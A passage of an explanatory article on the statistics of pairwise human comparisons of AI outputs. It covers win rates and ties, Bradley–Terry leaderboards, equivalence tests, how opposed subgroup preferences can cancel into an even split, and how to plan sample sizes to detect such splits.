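# Heterogeneous preferences in pairwise human evaluation of AI outputs

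## What a null result in a pairwise comparison can mean

In a pairwise comparison, a rater, who may be a paid participant or an ordinary user, sees two outputs from AI systems and says which is better or calls a tie. Companies use these comparisons to decide whether a new version of a system improves on the old one, and public leaderboards use them to rank systems from competing companies. The method suits tasks with no answer key, such as drafting a letter or telling a story, because the rater only has to state a preference.

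Many pairwise comparisons end close to an even split. This can mean that the two systems are about equally good, or that half the raters clearly prefer one and half clearly prefer the other, so their votes cancel out. Preferences are heterogeneous when they differ systematically between raters, prompts (the requests that users put to a system) or settings. Heterogeneous preferences are opposed when they differ in direction and not just in strength. A company that mistakes opposed preferences for indifference may choose between the systems on price and disappoint half its users.

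### Running and scoring a comparison

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known public version of pairwise comparison, a website that opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Other studies recruit their raters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) recruited 23,404 participants from 22 demographic groups in the United States and the United Kingdom. They held conversations with the models and judged them on several qualities as well as overall.

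The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, which depends on how the analyst treats ties. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons give system A 420 wins, system B 280 wins and 300 ties. If the analyst drops the ties, A's win rate is 420 out of 700, or 60%. If each tie counts as half a win for both systems, A's win rate is 57%. If the analyst divides A's wins by all comparisons, it is 42%, which looks like a defeat even though B won only 28%. All three conventions are in use. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, count them as half a win and discard the votes for "both are bad". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the win rate as wins over comparisons, which gives the third figure whenever the comparisons include ties. Dropping ties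 and counting them as half a win both give 50% when A and B win equally often. Otherwise, counting ties as half a win brings the win rate closer to 50%, and more ties bring it closer still. The win rates in the examples below leave ties out.

A tie is also weaker evidence than it seems that two systems are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of arena votes in which 30–40% of the outcomes were ties. They had a language model grade the prompts of 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two systems' ratings made almost no difference. Many ties may therefore mean only that the prompts were too easy to separate the systems. The frequency of ties also varies with the question asked. Petrova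 and colleagues recorded ties in 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of verdicts on the overall winner.

A "both are bad" vote compares the answers with the rater's own standard rather than with each other, and that standard changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena pairs in which neither model changed. In fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of these votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If an analyst counts each one as half a win for each model, such a pair will drift towards an even split even if nobody's preference between the two models has changed.

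The preference margin is the win rate minus one half, so a win rate of 56% is a margin of 6 points, and zero means that neither system is preferred. Any sample of votes only estimates the true margin. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty: a procedure that produces such intervals will cover the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the Wilson interval. If A wins $a$ votes and B wins $b$, so that $n = a + b$, the two ends of the interval for A's win rate are, with $z = 1.96$:

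$$\frac{a + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{ab/n + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n + z^2}$$

The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 40% to 60% with 50 wins in 100 votes, and from about 49% to 51% with 5,000 wins in 10,000. These intervals assume that votes are independent. Fifty votes from one person usually carry less information about the public than one vote each from fifty people.

Leaderboards compare dozens of systems, and few pairs meet often enough for a precise win rate of their own. The Bradley–Terry model fills the gap. It gives each system one score, and derives the chance that A beats B from the difference between the scores:

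$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_B - s_A}}$$

The analyst chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. LMArena, the company that grew out of the Chatbot Arena project, fits this model for its leaderboards and computes a confidence interval for each score. Published scores are usually rescaled so that a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one. Moondra and colleagues found that only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on the site in May 2026. By the formula, a 50-point gap gives the first model a win rate of about 57% against the fiftieth, although they report 53%.

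The formula has no term for the rater. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, object that the model treats every vote as if it came from one average person. Chiang and colleagues note that the estimated scores behave well statistically even if the model's assumption about win rates is false. A narrow confidence interval therefore shows that the votes give a precise estimate of the average score, but it isn't evidence that raters agree.

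### Failing to detect a difference, and showing that it is small

A null preference is an overall margin whose confidence interval includes zero. The votes have not revealed a difference, but one may still exist, and it may not be small. For example, after 100 evenly split votes, either system could still have a true win rate of 58%.

To claim that a difference is small, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first fixes a band within which a difference would not matter, say win rates from 48% to 52%. The evaluator can call the systems equivalent to within 2 points only if the votes rule out both a true win rate of 48% or less and one of 52% or more. At the usual 5% level, this means that the 90% confidence interval must lie wholly inside the band. For 100 evenly split votes, that interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so the test fails. For 10,000, it runs from 49.2% to 50.8%,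 so the test succeeds. The width of the band is a practical judgment rather than a statistical one, since a 2-point margin may be trivial for a free chatbot but matter a good deal to a company with a hundred million users.

People confuse the two claims often enough that Lee devotes a paper to the distinction. Among 34 Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each, six had margins of 10 points or less, with a median of 7.2 points. The number of votes required grows with the inverse square of the margin, and a study would need about 506 decisive votes for a 90% chance of detecting a 7.2-point margin. A null result from a smaller study of such a pair mainly reflects the small number of votes, and Lee wants evaluators to report it as underpowered.

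Leaderboard readers can mistake a null result for evidence of equivalence. Arena (formerly LMArena) shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. If two models have the same spread, their confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap only because there are few votes, so a shared spread does not establish that the models are equivalent.

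Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the average across raters. Ten thousand evenly split votes establish that the overall margin is below 1 point, but not how large the margin is in any particular group of raters.

### Four explanations of an even split

An even split can occur because raters find the outputs equal, vote carelessly, or have opposed preferences that cancel out, or because the sample is too small to show a real overall preference. The total is the same in each case, but the explanations predict different things about other features of the data.

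| Explanation | Ties | Same rater, same two outputs, second vote | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters find the outputs equal | Many, if the form offers a tie | Ties again; forced choices match about half the time | Near 50% in every group |
| Votes are careless | A share that does not vary with the outputs | Matches at chance level, even where one output is plainly better | Near 50% in every group |
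| The sample is too small | No particular share | Matches more often than chance, if raters do have preferences | Wide intervals; the overall margin leaves zero as votes accumulate |
| Opposed preferences cancel | Few, if the preferences are strong | Raters tend to repeat their own choice | Above 50% in some groups and below it in others |

Indifference and carelessness are hard to tell apart when raters can't choose a tie, because an attentive rater who sees no difference has to guess, just as a careless one does. Including a few control pairs in which one output is plainly worse separates the two, since an attentive rater will reject the worse output, while a careless one will reject it only half the time.

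Careless votes shrink the measured margin, but nearly every vote would have to be careless to reduce a clear preference to zero. If a share $c$ of the votes are coin flips, a true margin of $\delta$ becomes $(1-c)\delta$. With 30% of votes careless, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 57%. Votes from a rater who always clicks on the left have the same effect, provided that the platform assigns the sides at random. A more realistic cause of a null result is a weak preference combined with careless votes. If the true win rate is 54% and half the votes are careless, the measured rate is about 52%, and the evaluator needs about four times as many votes to detect the preference.

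To check for this problem, Chen and colleagues tracked the stronger model's share of decisive votes, which would move towards one half if voters paid less attention or could no longer tell the answers apart. In 2024 the trend was 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. This is evidence against growing carelessness on the platform, but it doesn't show how much careless voting there was throughout, because a constant amount would produce no trend. The data also include repeated votes by the same voters on the same pair of models, but not on the same two outputs, so they cannot replace the second vote in the table.

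Full cancellation requires a coincidence, because the groups must have opposite preferences and their sizes and margins must also balance. An even result alone is not enough reason to assume it. Partial cancellation requires only that two groups have opposite preferences. The overall margin is then closer to zero than the larger of the two groups' margins, which is often enough to produce a null result in a study of a few hundred votes.

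Counting opposed votes cannot show whether groups with opposite preferences are cancelling each other out. Moondra and colleagues analysed some 89,000 comparisons of 52 models and report that 72.28% of the decisive votes cancel ("nearly two-thirds" in their abstract), meaning that each is offset by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. Raters who all had the same preferences could also produce this figure. If every rater chose A with a probability of 64%, then 36% of votes would go to B and offset an equal number for A, so 72% of all votes would cancel. If every rater were indifferent but had to choose, nearly all votes would cancel. Evidence for opposed groups has to come from votes sorted by group. Moondra and colleagues also offer such evidence, in rankings they fitted separately for each language.

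### The overall win rate as a weighted average

Suppose that the raters fall into $k$ groups. Group $g$ casts a share $w_g$ of the votes and chooses A at a rate $p_g$. The overall win rate is then

$$W = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_kp_k,$$

and, since the shares add up to one, the overall margin is the same weighted average of the group margins:

$$W - \tfrac{1}{2} = w_1\left(p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \dots + w_k\left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

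With two groups, the total is zero when their margins have opposite signs and each group's margin times its share of votes is the same size. Because the weights are shares of votes rather than of people, a group that votes more often gets more weight. If the analyst drops ties, a group that calls many ties gets less weight.

Suppose an evaluation collects 10,000 decisive, independent votes, half from raters under 35, who choose A 56% of the time, and half from older raters, who choose A 44% of the time. A receives 2,800 votes from the younger raters and 2,200 from the older ones, so its overall win rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 51%. This null result is precise enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 percentage point either side.

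The two age groups' win rates, however, differ by 12 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 1 point. The gap is therefore about 12 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. The same votes that show no overall preference are very strong evidence that the age groups differ, and the evaluator only had to record raters' ages to see it. Estimating the margin separately for each kind of rater is a conditional analysis, and the difference between the groups' margins is an interaction.

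The null also depends on who took part. Had 70% of the raters been young and the rest older, with everyone's tastes unchanged, A would have won $0.7 \times 56 + 0.3 \times 44 = 52.4\%$ of the votes. That is nearly 5 standard errors above one half, so A would have been the clear winner. With 70% older raters, A would have got 47.6%, and B would have won by the same margin. About 58% young raters would be enough for the interval to exclude an even split. Three honest laboratories that recruited raters differently could therefore report a win for A, a win for B and a tie, all without arithmetic errors. Each would need to state the population to which its result applies.

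The formula shows that a null can also arise when no groups have opposing preferences. Suppose 5% of the votes come from a group that chooses A 60% of the time, and everyone else is indifferent. The overall win rate is then 50.5%. With 10,000 votes, its confidence interval still includes 50%, although the group's own 500 votes put its win rate for A more than 4 standard errors above 50%. The indifferent majority has diluted the group's preference. If the overall margin is exactly zero and one group has a non-zero margin, another group must have an opposite margin, but real studies only establish that the overall margin is near zero.

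Haghtalab and colleagues construct two hypothetical populations that rank six models. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from *a* to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second has ten groups of equal size, each with a different ranking. The two populations give identical win rates for every pair of models, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them identical leaderboards. In the population of ten groups, every user who tries the top three models finds a favourite among them. In the divided population, the top three are the models that 40% of users like least. If each vote records only the winner and the loser, collecting more votes cannot reveal which population they came from. The evaluator has to know something about the raters, or at least which votes came from the same person. The Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used did not identify voters, so they had to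 treat each vote as a separate user.

### Strength and sign, raters and prompts

Groups can differ in how strongly they prefer a system or in which system they prefer, and the two cases call for different decisions. If young raters choose A 70% of the time and older raters choose it 55% of the time, the groups are 15 points apart, but both prefer A. A therefore wins in any mixture of the two, and there is little reason not to offer it. If the rates are 56% and 44%, the gap is only 12 points, but the choice is harder because any single system goes against the preference of one group.

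For each pair of models, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) computes the probability that two different groups, drawn in proportion to their number of comparisons, have margins of opposite sign. This directly measures whether groups prefer different models, but it needs careful interpretation when groups are small or pairs are close. Two groups of indifferent raters will almost never split at exactly 50%, so their estimated margins will have opposite signs about half the time by chance. The sign of a group's margin is informative only when the interval around the margin excludes zero.

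Group results also hide variation within the group. A win rate of 56% among the young could mean that every young rater leans slightly towards A, or that 56% of them always choose A and the rest never do. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) plotted each annotator's preferences between stories separately and found a "heterogeneous patchwork", whereas a language model acting as judge showed a nearly uniform preference for one class of models.

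The formula applies to kinds of prompt as well as groups of people, so a null result can occur even when raters agree with one another completely. Suppose that young and old raters alike choose A 60% of the time for coding and 40% of the time for writing. If half the prompts concern coding, A's overall win rate is 50%. But if raters bring their own prompts, as they do on Chatbot Arena, and coding makes up 80% of young raters' prompts but only 20% of older raters' prompts, the young will choose A $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 40 = 56\%$ of the time and the old 44%. These figures match the earlier example, even though age has no effect on taste here. A company might offer different systems to different users if tastes differ by age, but if they differ by task, it should send coding prompts to A and writing prompts to B for all users.

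To separate the two, several raters must judge the same prompt, which rarely happens in Arena votes. Lee splits the variance of votes into a part between prompts and a part within them. For Chatbot Arena, the median is 0.102 between prompts and 0.000 within them. But Lee also observes that hardly any prompt on the site occurs twice. When a prompt has a single vote, the effects of the prompt, the rater's taste and chance are all counted as variance between prompts, so the 0.000 does not show that raters agree on any given prompt. MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed list of prompts, does show some variance within prompts (0.015, against 0.066 between them).

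### The relation to Simpson's paradox

The conflict between groups on Arena resembles Simpson's paradox only loosely, though the comparison is common and Moondra and colleagues make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) opens with a broad definition that covers any association that appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into parts. A null result that splits into 56% and 44% fits that definition. The stricter and more surprising version, association reversal, requires the parts to agree with one another while the whole differs from them.

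In the encyclopedia's example of a medical trial, 50% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients recover. Yet treated men recover more often than untreated men (61% against 57%), and treated women recover more often than untreated women (44% against 40%). Each group's overall recovery rate is an average weighted by its mix of men and women. Women recover less often in this trial, and they make up a larger share of the treated group (27 of 40 patients) than of the untreated group (5 of 12).

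In a direct comparison of A and B, every vote for A is also a vote against B, so the same group weights apply to both. The overall win rate is a weighted average of the group win rates and must lie between the lowest and the highest. If A wins more than half the votes in every group, it also wins overall, whatever the mix of groups, which makes a strict reversal impossible. In the age example, the preferences cancel in the average because the groups really do disagree.

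When two systems are compared indirectly, pooled votes can rank them in the opposite order from every group of raters. Suppose that A and B are never compared with each other, but each is compared with a third system, C. Young raters choose A over C 60% of the time and B over C 62% of the time. Older raters choose A over C 40% of the time and B over C 42% of the time. B does better in both groups, but if young raters cast 80% of A's votes and only 20% of B's, A scores 56% against C and B scores 46%. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard relies on many such indirect comparisons. Assigning pairs to raters at random prevents the reversal by giving the systems the same mixture of raters, and Chatbot Arena does choose pairs without regard to who is voting. However, systems join and leave the site at different dates, so the raters who judged one system may differ from those who judged another.

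The coding example shows a pattern closely related to a reversal. Age and preference are associated across all prompts, but not among coding prompts or writing prompts taken separately. The encyclopedia calls this Yule's Association Paradox. An evaluator who looked only at the breakdown by age would give older users system B, even for coding, where 60% of both older and younger raters reject it.

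## Planning a comparison that can reveal subgroup preferences

The evaluator in the 56/44 example could detect the split between age groups because they had recorded ages and collected 5,000 votes from each group. Many comparisons lack such records or enough votes, and later analysis cannot supply either. An evaluator who suspects that an even split may hide opposed preferences therefore has to decide whom to recruit, what to show them and how many votes to collect before voting begins.

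### Choosing and recruiting the groups

The most useful groups to compare are those where a difference in preferences would change a decision. A company that could offer one system to beginners and another to professional programmers should ask raters about their experience. A company that can offer only one system may care more about whether it would suit users in each country. Groups can also be kinds of prompt. A short list of groups keeps the cost down, because the evaluator has to collect enough comparisons for each one, and it reduces the risk of finding a false difference. Raters should answer the background questions before they see any outputs, so that the outputs can't influence their answers.

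A sample that mirrors the population will contain few members of small groups. Evaluators can fix this by setting a quota for each group, as Petrova and colleagues did with their 22 demographic groups, and reweighting the results when estimating the overall margin. The right quota size depends on the difference the evaluator hopes to find.

### How many votes a difference takes

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, if that difference exists. By convention, planners aim for 80% power in a test at the 5% level, which requires the true value to lie about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. When the split is close to even, each decisive vote has a variance of about 1/4, so the margin from $n$ independent votes has a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Setting a common margin $d$ equal to 2.80 of these standard errors gives

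$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2}{4d^2} \approx \frac{1.96}{d^2}.$$

(This 1.96 matches the 1.96 standard errors above only by coincidence.) Now suppose that one group casts a share $s$ of the votes and another group casts the rest. The variance of the difference between their win rates is the sum of two variances, $1/(4sn) + 1/(4(1-s)n)$, which equals $1/(4ns(1-s))$. To detect a difference $D$, the evaluator needs

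$$n \approx \frac{1.96}{D^2\,s(1-s)}.$$

If two equal halves have margins of $+d$ and $-d$, then $D = 2d$ and $s(1-s) = 1/4$, so the formula reduces to $1.96/d^2$. Detecting opposed halves therefore takes no more votes than detecting a margin $d$ that everyone shares. In the 56/44 example, about 544 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between age groups, whereas a test of the overall margin would not detect it at any sample size.

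Differences in strength between groups that prefer the same system are much harder to detect. Suppose that A wins 56% of votes overall, with 57.5% in one half and 54.5% in the other. The 3-point difference between the halves is half the overall margin of 6 points above 50%, and detecting it takes 16 times as many votes, about 8,700. The statistician Andrew Gelman derives this factor in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With equal groups, an interaction (the difference between the groups' effects) has twice the standard error of the average effect. If it is also half as large, it is a quarter as many standard errors from zero, so detecting it takes 16 times the sample. Gelman offers 16 as a default when the effect is fairly stable. The factor falls to 4 if the effect is three times as large in one group as in the other, and to 1 if only one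 group shows any effect. If two equal halves prefer different systems, the difference between them always takes fewer votes to detect than the overall margin does.

Gelman also calculates that a study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size, and that the few interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true size. With 544 votes and a true difference of 3 points, a significant estimate would typically be about 10 points.

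The evaluator also needs more votes when one group is small. If one group casts 5% of the votes, $s(1-s)$ is 0.0475 instead of 0.25, and the evaluator needs 5.3 times as many votes as with equal halves. A 12-point difference would take about 2,900 votes instead of 544. A quota that brings the small group up to half the sample avoids this but makes the overall margin less precise. After reweighting the group to its true 5%, the evaluator needs about 1.8 times as many votes as with a proportional sample to estimate that margin equally precisely.

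To show that two groups prefer different systems, and not just that their preferences differ, an evaluator needs a statistically significant margin in each group. If the margins are 6 points in opposite directions, 544 votes from each group give each margin an 80% chance of reaching significance, but only a 64% chance that both will. Lee plans for 90% power in each group, which replaces 1.96 in the first formula with 2.63. This requires 731 votes from each group and gives a chance of about 81% that both margins reach significance.

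### What margins to expect

Lee's analysis of existing datasets gives some idea of the margins that a planner may face. Among the 34 frequently compared Chatbot Arena pairs, the median margin was 32 points, which 26 votes would detect with 90% power. At the 10th percentile it was 8.2 points, which would take 395. Close pairs occurred in every dataset:

| Dataset | What raters compared | Share with margins of 10 points or less |
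|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Chat answers to their own prompts | 17.6% of 34 pairs |
| MT-Bench | Chat answers to fixed prompts | 20% of 15 pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic | Generated images | 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons |
| BigCodeArena | Code that they could run | 41% of 66 pairs |

The three close pairs on MT-Bench had a median margin of 3.7 points, which would take 1,878 votes to detect. The last two shares are rough, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes, where one changed vote moves the win rate by 10 points. Lee also notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes on Chatbot Arena, so the median of 32 points is probably too optimistic. Two successive versions of the same system may well be closer.

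Lee recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the margin, then using the formula to set the budget. If the estimate is below about 5 points, the evaluator should expect to need around 1,000 votes and either switch to curated prompts or report the study as underpowered. In Lee's example, a pilot with a 56% win rate in 50 votes leads to a budget of 731 votes. But the 95% interval around that win rate runs from 42% to 69%, so the pilot gives only a very rough estimate of the margin. It is safer to plan for the smallest margin that would change the decision. Such a pilot can also hide subgroup preferences. If two equal groups had opposite preferences, the overall margin would be near zero, and the evaluator might abandon the comparison as needing too many votes when a few hundred more, sorted by group, would reveal the split.

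### Self-written or shared prompts

Raters who write their own prompts test the systems on what they actually want to do, but group and prompt are then confounded, as in the earlier example where young raters brought more coding tasks. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collects conversations between language models and people from several regions of the world. In this dataset, 11% of the estimated links between participants' identity and their choice of topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people. The dataset also contains clusters of near-identical prompts from people of different backgrounds. An analyst can compare groups within these clusters, but this discards most of the data.

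Giving all raters the same prompts keeps differences in prompts from being confounded with differences in preference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven readers judged the same 60 pairs of stories. Overall they chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, but individual readers ranged from 36.7% to 80%. Since everyone read the same stories, different prompts cannot explain that range. But a fixed list of prompts is less realistic, because it may leave out the tasks on which groups differ. One compromise is to sample prompts written by members of every group and have all groups judge the full list.

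Lee advises using open-ended prompts for realism or broad coverage, and curated prompts for ranking systems on a limited budget. The main evidence is that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena, which uses open-ended prompts, as on MT-Bench, which uses curated ones. Lee also says curated prompts produce larger margins, but the evidence for this is less clear. Subsamples of 50 or 100 votes separated the systems more easily on MT-Bench, yet the median margin was smaller there, at 28.5 points against 32.1 on Chatbot Arena.

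Curating prompts can also defeat the purpose of a subgroup study. A prompt on which two groups disagree will show a small overall margin, so an evaluator who keeps only the prompts that separate the systems will discard the divisive ones. The same risk applies to a two-stage design that Lee tested, in which later votes go to the kinds of prompt with the largest margins in a first round. When Lee replayed existing votes, this design raised average power only from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench and did not improve it on Chatbot Arena.

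When raters share prompts, the evaluator can use extra votes to add new prompts or more raters per prompt. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the better choice depends on the aim, and cites work in which new items can be the better use of a large budget for binary comparisons. In either case, a subgroup study should have every prompt judged by at least one member of each group.

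### The order of the outputs and the option of a tie

Some raters favour whichever output appears first or on the left. If system A always appeared on the left, and young raters tended to click left while older raters tended to click right, the votes would differ between age groups even if their tastes were the same. Randomising the order separately for every vote prevents this. The evaluator should also record the order to check for such habits in each group.

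In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters hear two anonymous samples in random order and give an overall verdict. The interface locks this verdict before showing six more detailed questions, so raters cannot adjust it to fit their later answers.

The speech study also lets raters answer "both good" or "both bad". *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* acknowledges that its forced-choice design, which lacks such options, may turn indifference into an apparent preference. Offering ties reduces the number of decisive votes. The median tie rate in Lee's Chatbot Arena data was 11.4%, but 21.1% among pairs with margins of 10 points or less. At the higher rate, an evaluator who needs 544 decisive votes should plan for about 690 comparisons, and for more in any group that chooses ties more often.

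### How many votes to take from each rater

The sample sizes so far assume independent votes, but a rater who leans towards A on one prompt is likely to lean towards A on the next. The design effect measures the resulting loss of information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. If each rater casts $m$ votes, and $r$ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater, the design effect is

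$$1 + (m-1)r.$$

The evaluator multiplies the required number of votes by this factor. The estimates of variation between readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* imply an $r$ of around 0.1, although seven readers are too few to establish it with any precision. With $r = 0.1$, the 544 independent votes of the earlier example become:

| Votes per rater | Design effect | Total votes | Raters |
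|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 544 | 544 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 762 | 153 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,578 | 79 |
| 150 | 15.9 | 8,650 | 58 |

Increasing the votes per rater from 1 to 5 means recruiting nearly 400 fewer raters and collecting about 200 more votes in total. Increasing them from 20 to 150, the number in the speech study, would mean only 21 fewer raters and some 7,000 more votes. The study still needs more than 54 raters, however many votes each one casts. Where recruiting is expensive and votes are cheap, 5 to 20 votes per rater is a reasonable compromise at this value of $r$.

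The evaluator should estimate $r$ within each group. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, illustrates why. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only about 407 independent ones. In one comparison between groups of prompts, the design effect was 3.83 when calculated within the groups and 5.35 when calculated across them, because the second calculation treated the difference between groups as correlation within prompts. If groups of raters had opposed preferences, calculating $r$ across the groups would inflate it in the same way, and the correction would then make that difference harder to detect.

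If every rater judges every kind of prompt, the design effect would overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between kinds of prompt. A rater's general leaning towards A raises A's win rate on both coding and writing, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one win rate from the other.

In the analysis, clustered standard errors take account of repeated votes without a separate estimate of $r$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for related test questions, and it works equally well for votes by the same rater. If $y_{ic}$ is 1 when rater $c$ chooses A in comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise, $W$ is A's win rate and $\text{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error, then

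$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (y_{ic} - W)(y_{jc} - W).$$

Two votes by the same rater add to the sum if they agree and usually subtract from it if they differ. The correction is unreliable with few raters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, raters) and notes that with 11 to 20, a test at the 5% level can give false positives 8–12% of the time. This suggests recruiting at least 50 raters for each group.

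Ignoring that the same raters judged multiple items can make a study look far more conclusive than it is. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled existing ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness to simulate comparisons between two models. In the toxicity data, the same raters had judged batches of 20 comments. Keeping these batches together in the simulation raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Lee reports that clustering votes by prompt makes almost no difference on Chatbot Arena, but this check could not have detected correlation within raters.

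Votes from different raters can also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who judge outputs for AI training often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. How strongly this correlates their votes is an open question, but by Lee's formula, a correlation of only 0.001 among all votes would make it impossible to detect a 5-point margin with 90% power, however many votes the evaluator collected. Using several vendors helps if each supplies raters from every group. If one vendor supplied the young raters and another the older ones, the effect of different training or pay could be mistaken for an effect of age.

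### Registering the analysis

After settling the design and before collecting votes, the evaluator can publish a dated plan that specifies the groups, the smallest difference that matters, how ties will be treated, the rules for excluding raters and the number of votes at which collection will stop. Gelman describes interactions as the "escape valve" of weak research, because researchers who find no average effect can search subgroups until they find one. An evaluator who finds no overall preference may be tempted to do the same, and the plan shows readers which comparisons the evaluator originally intended to make.

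*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, calculates in advance the smallest effect that each test could detect. It raised the number of prompt pairs in the test for one-sided refusals from 30 to 50 because the calculation showed that 30 would detect only flagrant cases. Only tests that pool all subject areas count as confirmatory, while single areas with 30–40 pairs receive intervals but no significance test. The analysis software labels anything below 25 pairs "insufficient sample", so nobody can relax that rule after seeing the results.

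When ties, repeated raters and unequal groups make the formulas too crude, the evaluator can simulate the study instead. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to choose its sample sizes, with 24 simulated systems and blocks of 30 comparisons in random order. The recovered ranking met the criterion in 87% of simulated studies with 60 blocks and 92% with 80 blocks. For a subgroup study, the evaluator would simulate votes from two groups with preference margins in opposite directions, run the planned analysis on those votes, and count how often it detects the difference.

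### Open sites, recruited panels and registered users

An open site such as Chatbot Arena collects many votes cheaply, on tasks that visitors chose themselves. But the evaluator can't set quotas for anonymous visitors, and can group their votes only by features of the conversation, such as its language. If the data don't link votes by the same person, the evaluator also can't calculate a design effect. With a recruited panel, the evaluator can set quotas, give raters the same prompts and fix the number of votes from each rater. A panel costs more, and paid raters may care less about the answers than people who needed them.

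Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that falls between the two. Verified users, with one account each, talk to models of their choice in the company's chat application. The application occasionally offers them a comparison between the current model's next answer and another model's. They can decline before seeing either answer. If they accept, they see both answers without the models' names and choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad".

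Scale AI knows its users' age, education, continent and language because they are registered. Repeated votes by the same person are a minor problem because about 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons. But the groups are very uneven in size. People with no more than a high-school education make up 5.1% of users, and those aged 55 or over make up 7.4%. If they vote as often as everyone else, comparing the less educated group with the remaining users takes roughly 5.2 times as many votes as comparing equal halves with the same precision. For the older group, it takes roughly 3.6 times as many. Scale AI analyses only segments with at least 100 users to protect privacy, which may rule out combinations such as older users with little education.

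In each pair, one model is always the one the user was already talking to, so people who like a model will judge it more often than others do. Scale AI adjusts for any average advantage of the current model, but the mix of raters can still differ between pairs, which can distort indirect comparisons.

Scale AI adjusts its leaderboard scores for length, formatting and loading time, because an answer 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. The adjustment assumes that all users have the same taste in style. If one group preferred long answers and another short ones, the estimated effect of length could be close to zero, and the adjusted scores would hide the disagreement. To detect it, an evaluator has to estimate the effect of length separately for each group.

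## Comparing preferences between known groups of raters and prompts

When the votes are in, the evaluator can compare the groups named in the plan. Suppose that the 544-vote study from the planning example turns out as expected. The evaluator begins with a table of A's win rate in each group:

| Raters | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 152 | 120 | 55.9% | 49.9% to 61.7% |
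| 35 and over | 120 | 152 | 44.1% | 38.3% to 50.1% |
| All | 272 | 272 | 50.0% | 45.8% to 54.2% |

All three intervals include 50%, though two of them barely do. An evaluator who tested each age group against an even split would find no significant preference in either group and might conclude that age makes no difference.

### Testing the difference between two groups

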